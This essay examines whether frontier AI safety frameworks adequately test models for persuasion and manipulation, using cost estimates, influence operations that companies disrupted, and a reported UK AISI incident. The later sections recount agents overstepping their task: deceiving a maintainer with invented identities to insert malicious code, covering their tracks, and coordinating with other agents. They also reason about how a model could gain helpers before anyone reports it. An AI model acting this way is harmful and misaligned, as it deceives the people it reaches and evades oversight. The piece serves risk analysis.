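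In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament feared a draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. METR's later template, based on the final Code, includes manipulation among the risks a developer always assesses.

The European rules also brought persuasion back into OpenAI's published policies. In May 2026, the company released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The framework covers the same four risks as METR's template and sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A fraud that took $1,000 from each of a million people would reach that sum if regulators counted the whole campaign as one incident.

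OpenAI nevertheless treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It has three tiers each for cyber attack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of the other risks before release, but its approach to assessing manipulation is still at an early stage. It also argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. The document is a public summary for the purposes of the Code, so OpenAI may have worked out more of its approach internally.

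OpenAI's argument for monitoring is strongest for influence operations. A campaign may leave patterns across hundreds of accounts that no test of a single conversation could reveal. Monitoring works less well for a private conversation in which a model slowly gains an official's trust, because there may be nothing suspicious to find until the official acts. It also can't show in advance whether a new model is unusually manipulative.

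OpenAI said at the time that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the April 2025 version of that framework still leaves out persuasion. Three months after that statement, the company was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's tighter safeguards, neither of them persuasion: the attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

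OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still linked to the April 2025 framework when it placed Astra at that level. OpenAI's later measures included training models without internet access and being able to stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Both measures help contain a model during research, but neither would limit what a released model says to its users.

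### What a model shows by staying below the thresholds

If a model reaches none of Google's thresholds, the company considers its risk acceptable because the model shouldn't have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This inability argument covers manipulation directly, so anyone who doubts it can ask whether the manipulation tests were large and realistic enough, without guessing how persuasion correlates with hacking.

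If a model stays below OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, that supports an inability argument for those three areas only. OpenAI doesn't claim more, and others would be wrong to conclude from the result that the model is safe in every respect, including persuasion.

Google's process also has a gap. Google runs a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, but for later versions it first checks whether the model's capabilities have increased materially. It bases that check on characteristics such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may add quick versions of its threshold tests. This seems reasonable for hacking, where a large gain in ability would often come with better coding and reasoning scores, but it is riskier for manipulation. In the British experiments, a newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive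 than an older one, apparently because of post-training alone. If a similar update to Gemini left its general benchmark scores almost unchanged, Google might not repeat its experiments with people.

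## Whether influence at scale needs technical skill

Developers could more easily defend leaving persuasion untested if a persuasive model also needed technical skill to do much harm. Reaching millions of people may take accounts, software, planning and months of persistence, and technical tests measure some of the skills involved. A developer could therefore accept that a small model argues well and still cite its failures at hacking and autonomous work as evidence that its arguments won't reach many people.

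How strong this reply is depends on how the model gets its audience. A human operator may find one for it, a popular chatbot already has one, and a model acting alone has to find its own.

### Reach, effect and what lasts

The number of people whose minds stay changed after a campaign is roughly

> people reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose a model talks with 10,000 people and raises support for its position by 10 percentage points. If 15% of that effect lasts, about the share that remained after some ten months in the British contest with human experts, the campaign gains

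> 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 150 lasting supporters.

If a model gains 150, one twice as persuasive would gain 300 with the same audience. With ten times the audience, the original model would gain 1,500, and one half as persuasive would still gain 750.

If the trend in the British experiments on 707 issues holds, doubling the best model's effect through size alone would take more than 20 million times as much training compute. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Ordinary content with a huge audience therefore usually has more impact than highly persuasive content with a typical audience.

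The three quantities aren't independent. A post that a million people scroll past will move each of them less than a long conversation would, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A tenfold rise in reach may therefore come with a large fall in the effect on each person. For fraud, the last quantity hardly matters, because a single payment is enough.

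Tappin's argument partly supports the developer. If harm depends mostly on reach, anything that limits a model's reach also limits the harm. But content can reach many people without technical skill, for example when a celebrity posts it, a television station broadcasts it or a campaign pays for advertising.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what a campaign would have to pay. They started from the idea that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to read or chat.

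To measure acceptance, researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with videos and real campaign advertisements in two experiments with more than 10,000 people. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos and advertisements. In a simulated campaign that also had to pay for voters' attention, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods.

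That is a useful saving, but the researchers found traditional methods much easier to scale. A campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who never asked for it, while a chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it about politics. The researchers concluded that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, but expected the risk to grow as more people used them.

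The estimate is partly out of date. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video on immigration. If a conversation still cost the same, the cost of persuading a voter would fall to between $32 and $49, but voters wouldn't be any more willing to start the conversation.

A campaign that pays for attention can use a model without technical skill, as long as it has money and staff or contractors who know how to buy advertising.

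### When people supply the technical means

Companies that run chatbots sometimes publish what they learn about the propagandists they ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for content that stays on one platform, to category six.

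| Operation | What the model did | What people supplied | Category and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run propaganda in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Topics, talking points and an existing radio station | Four: daily broadcasts, which local outlets also carried |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a France-based advertising agency (Anthropic) | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones | Websites and more than 300 social media accounts | Two: little visible engagement |
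| Election platform for Malaysia, linked to an Istanbul company (Anthropic) | Software for targeting voters and managing accounts, rewritten news | Voter data and about 1,000 fake accounts | Two: no sign of spread to real communities |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Batches of headlines, stories and image descriptions | One person's software and publishing set-up | Three: several platforms, no sign of a wider audience |
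| Two campaigns about American technology policy (OpenAI) | Comments, cartoons, work reports | Accounts and posting | One: little or no visible engagement |

The Central African operation reached the most people of those in the table, through a radio station. According to an investigation that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up the station in 2017, long before chatbots could write a script. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach came through state media. In another case, staff and contractors for Russian outlets used Claude much like a sub-editor, and some of its text went on air.

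Technical help from the model mattered most in the Malaysian operation. Claude wrote much of the software that managed the fake accounts, and the operators' own dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one politician's account. Anthropic couldn't verify those figures, and even if they were right, any views from fake accounts would not count as people reached. For the French network too, coordination was evidently much easier than attracting readers. Its sites once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, and it produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic examined attracted little attention.

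These cases are better evidence of who did what than of how well such campaigns can work. The companies stopped some operations before they could build an audience, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new. Neither company can monitor people who run models on their own computers. OpenAI notes that a Chinese programme it had described earlier favours locally run open models, so some of the more careful operators may never appear in these reports.

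Still, the division of labour is fairly consistent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise found that people who misuse its models typically combine them with websites and social media accounts. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most with production and monitoring, especially for groups with few resources, and expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult. The Bangladeshi operation fits that well, since one person with 29 Claude accounts generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, which would once have taken a small newsroom.

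A model's failure at hacking or laboratory biology doesn't hinder an operator like this, who never asks it to do either. Failure at ordinary programming is a little more reassuring. The operators of one of the Chinese campaigns asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins as well as for comments to post. A model that couldn't write the code would have been less useful to them, but they could have used a second model or hired a programmer. A developer would have more reason to be reassured if the model couldn't write fluently in the audience's language, but hacking tests don't measure fluency.

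### When a chatbot already has an audience

A popular chatbot doesn't have to look for people, because they come to it. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and five competitors had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Suppose a single chatbot had that many, 1% of them asked it about some disputed policy on a given day, and it slanted its answers enough to raise support for one side by a single percentage point. It would win over

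> 121,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 12,100 people.

At $100 each, matching that would cost a campaign about $1.2 million. The yearly total would be far less than 365 times the daily figure, because most of the effect would fade and many of the same people would be back the next day. But with an audience this large, even a slight effect in each conversation adds up.

A chatbot in this position doesn't need to create false accounts, get past a platform's defences or pass as a person. In the first of the 2025 experiments, Claude introduced itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI, and it had the same effect on both groups, immediately and five weeks later.

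Several parties could slant a chatbot's answers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models can decide which positions the models will argue for, so power could flow to those companies even if everyone had equal access. Nyhan and colleagues worry that governments that control AI development could build their preferred version of events into it. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors could gain control of widely used assistants. Taking over someone else's chatbot might well require hacking skill, but only on the attacker's part.

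Training could also leave a model with a bias that nobody intended. The model wouldn't have to plan a campaign to influence many people, since the same parameters generate every user's responses and the bias would recur across conversations.

A model's failure on technical tests gives almost no reason to think it can't influence people at scale. A model that fails long autonomous tasks is less likely to manage a slow campaign aimed at one user over many months, but slanting a single answer doesn't take that kind of planning. Checking what the model says about disputed subjects would be much more informative than testing whether it can break into a computer.

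Most popular chatbots run on capable models, but a small, cheap model that fails every technical test can also have a large audience on its first day if a company puts it into an app that already has millions of users.

### When a model acts alone

The developer's reply is a good one when a model has neither an operator nor users, because the model then has to do everything itself. It must open accounts and keep them, pay for whatever isn't free, and carry on when something goes wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms control access through authentication and verification, and they expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves.

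A campaign with many steps magnifies small weaknesses. If a plan has 50 steps, each of which must work, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in

> 0.95⁵⁰ = 8%

of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is 61%. Real campaigns are more forgiving, because losing one account needn't end them, and someone could start many copies of the model at once. But copies of a weak model will tend to get stuck in the same place.

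Tests of autonomous work are more relevant here than tests of hacking, because joining a forum doesn't require exploiting a software flaw. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, researchers set up and ran the accounts while the models wrote the comments. A model acting alone would have had to do both. If tests show that a model regularly fails to open an account, or abandons its task after a few hours, that is evidence that it couldn't run a large campaign by itself. Failure to find a flaw in how a program handles memory is much weaker evidence of this.

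In a recent accident, a model attempted both kinds of work. *Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes tests in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models, gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took actions nobody had asked for against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

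In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

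The agent needed technical skill to reach the maintainer. A model that couldn't write the code or set up the accounts would have failed earlier, so for a plan like this, bad results on technical tests are reassuring. Good results didn't guarantee success, because the agent still had to convince a person and couldn't.

The case also gives a reason for caution about failed tests. The agent started deceiving people while trying to solve a technical problem. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. That can't be the full explanation, since agents sometimes behaved this way even with the instructions they needed. But a model that can't solve a hacking challenge may have more reason to try manipulating someone, if it can reach them.

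A model without technical skill might also reach many people with another model's help. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it left. A model too weak to open an account could perhaps take over one that a stronger model set up. A developer who tests one model in isolation wouldn't discover this.

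AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. It can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and its investigation hasn't found any real-world harm from the events. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long line of activity, so they don't show that Mythos 5 is about eight times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to behave this way.

### Help from persuaded people

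A persuasive model might make up for a missing skill by getting a person to supply it. The agent in AISI's test sought this kind of help. It asked the maintainer for approval and sent other people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

How much a model can do by persuading a helper depends first on what the helper has to do. Approving a payment or running a program takes the right position or access but little skill. Producing a dangerous pathogen takes years of training that few people have, and a model that is weak in biology might fail to identify a qualified helper or catch the helper's mistakes. Failure on a biology test is therefore still fairly reassuring about biological weapons, even if the model is persuasive. A failed hacking test is less reassuring about theft, because some thefts require only one careless employee with a password.

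People are also slow. They sleep, consult colleagues and change their minds, and persuasion wears off. A plan that depends on several helpers may take weeks, and the model has to keep track of what it told each of them. Long autonomous tasks test some of the same abilities, so a model that fails at those tasks will probably manage only short requests.

Every request also gives someone a chance to refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose a model approaches people one at a time. Each has a 1% chance of giving effective help and a 5% chance of reporting the model, which ends the attempt. However many people it approaches, the chance that it gets help before anyone reports it is at most

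> 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 17%.

If the task is so specialised that only one person in a thousand is able and willing to help, the limit falls to 2%. Reaching more people can't raise it, because a larger audience also contains more people who will report the model. Shifting public opinion is different, because a few complaints needn't undo the rest of the campaign.

The limit disappears if a report doesn't stop the model. With the same 1% chance of help from each person, a model that could approach 300 people regardless of complaints would have a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. Reports may not stop an open model running on a criminal's computer, because the criminal can replace each banned account.

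Although the test was supervised, the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and was not discovered until 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped the tests within about an hour. Until then, people had to protect themselves. The maintainer turned down the code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file only in a secure environment. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.
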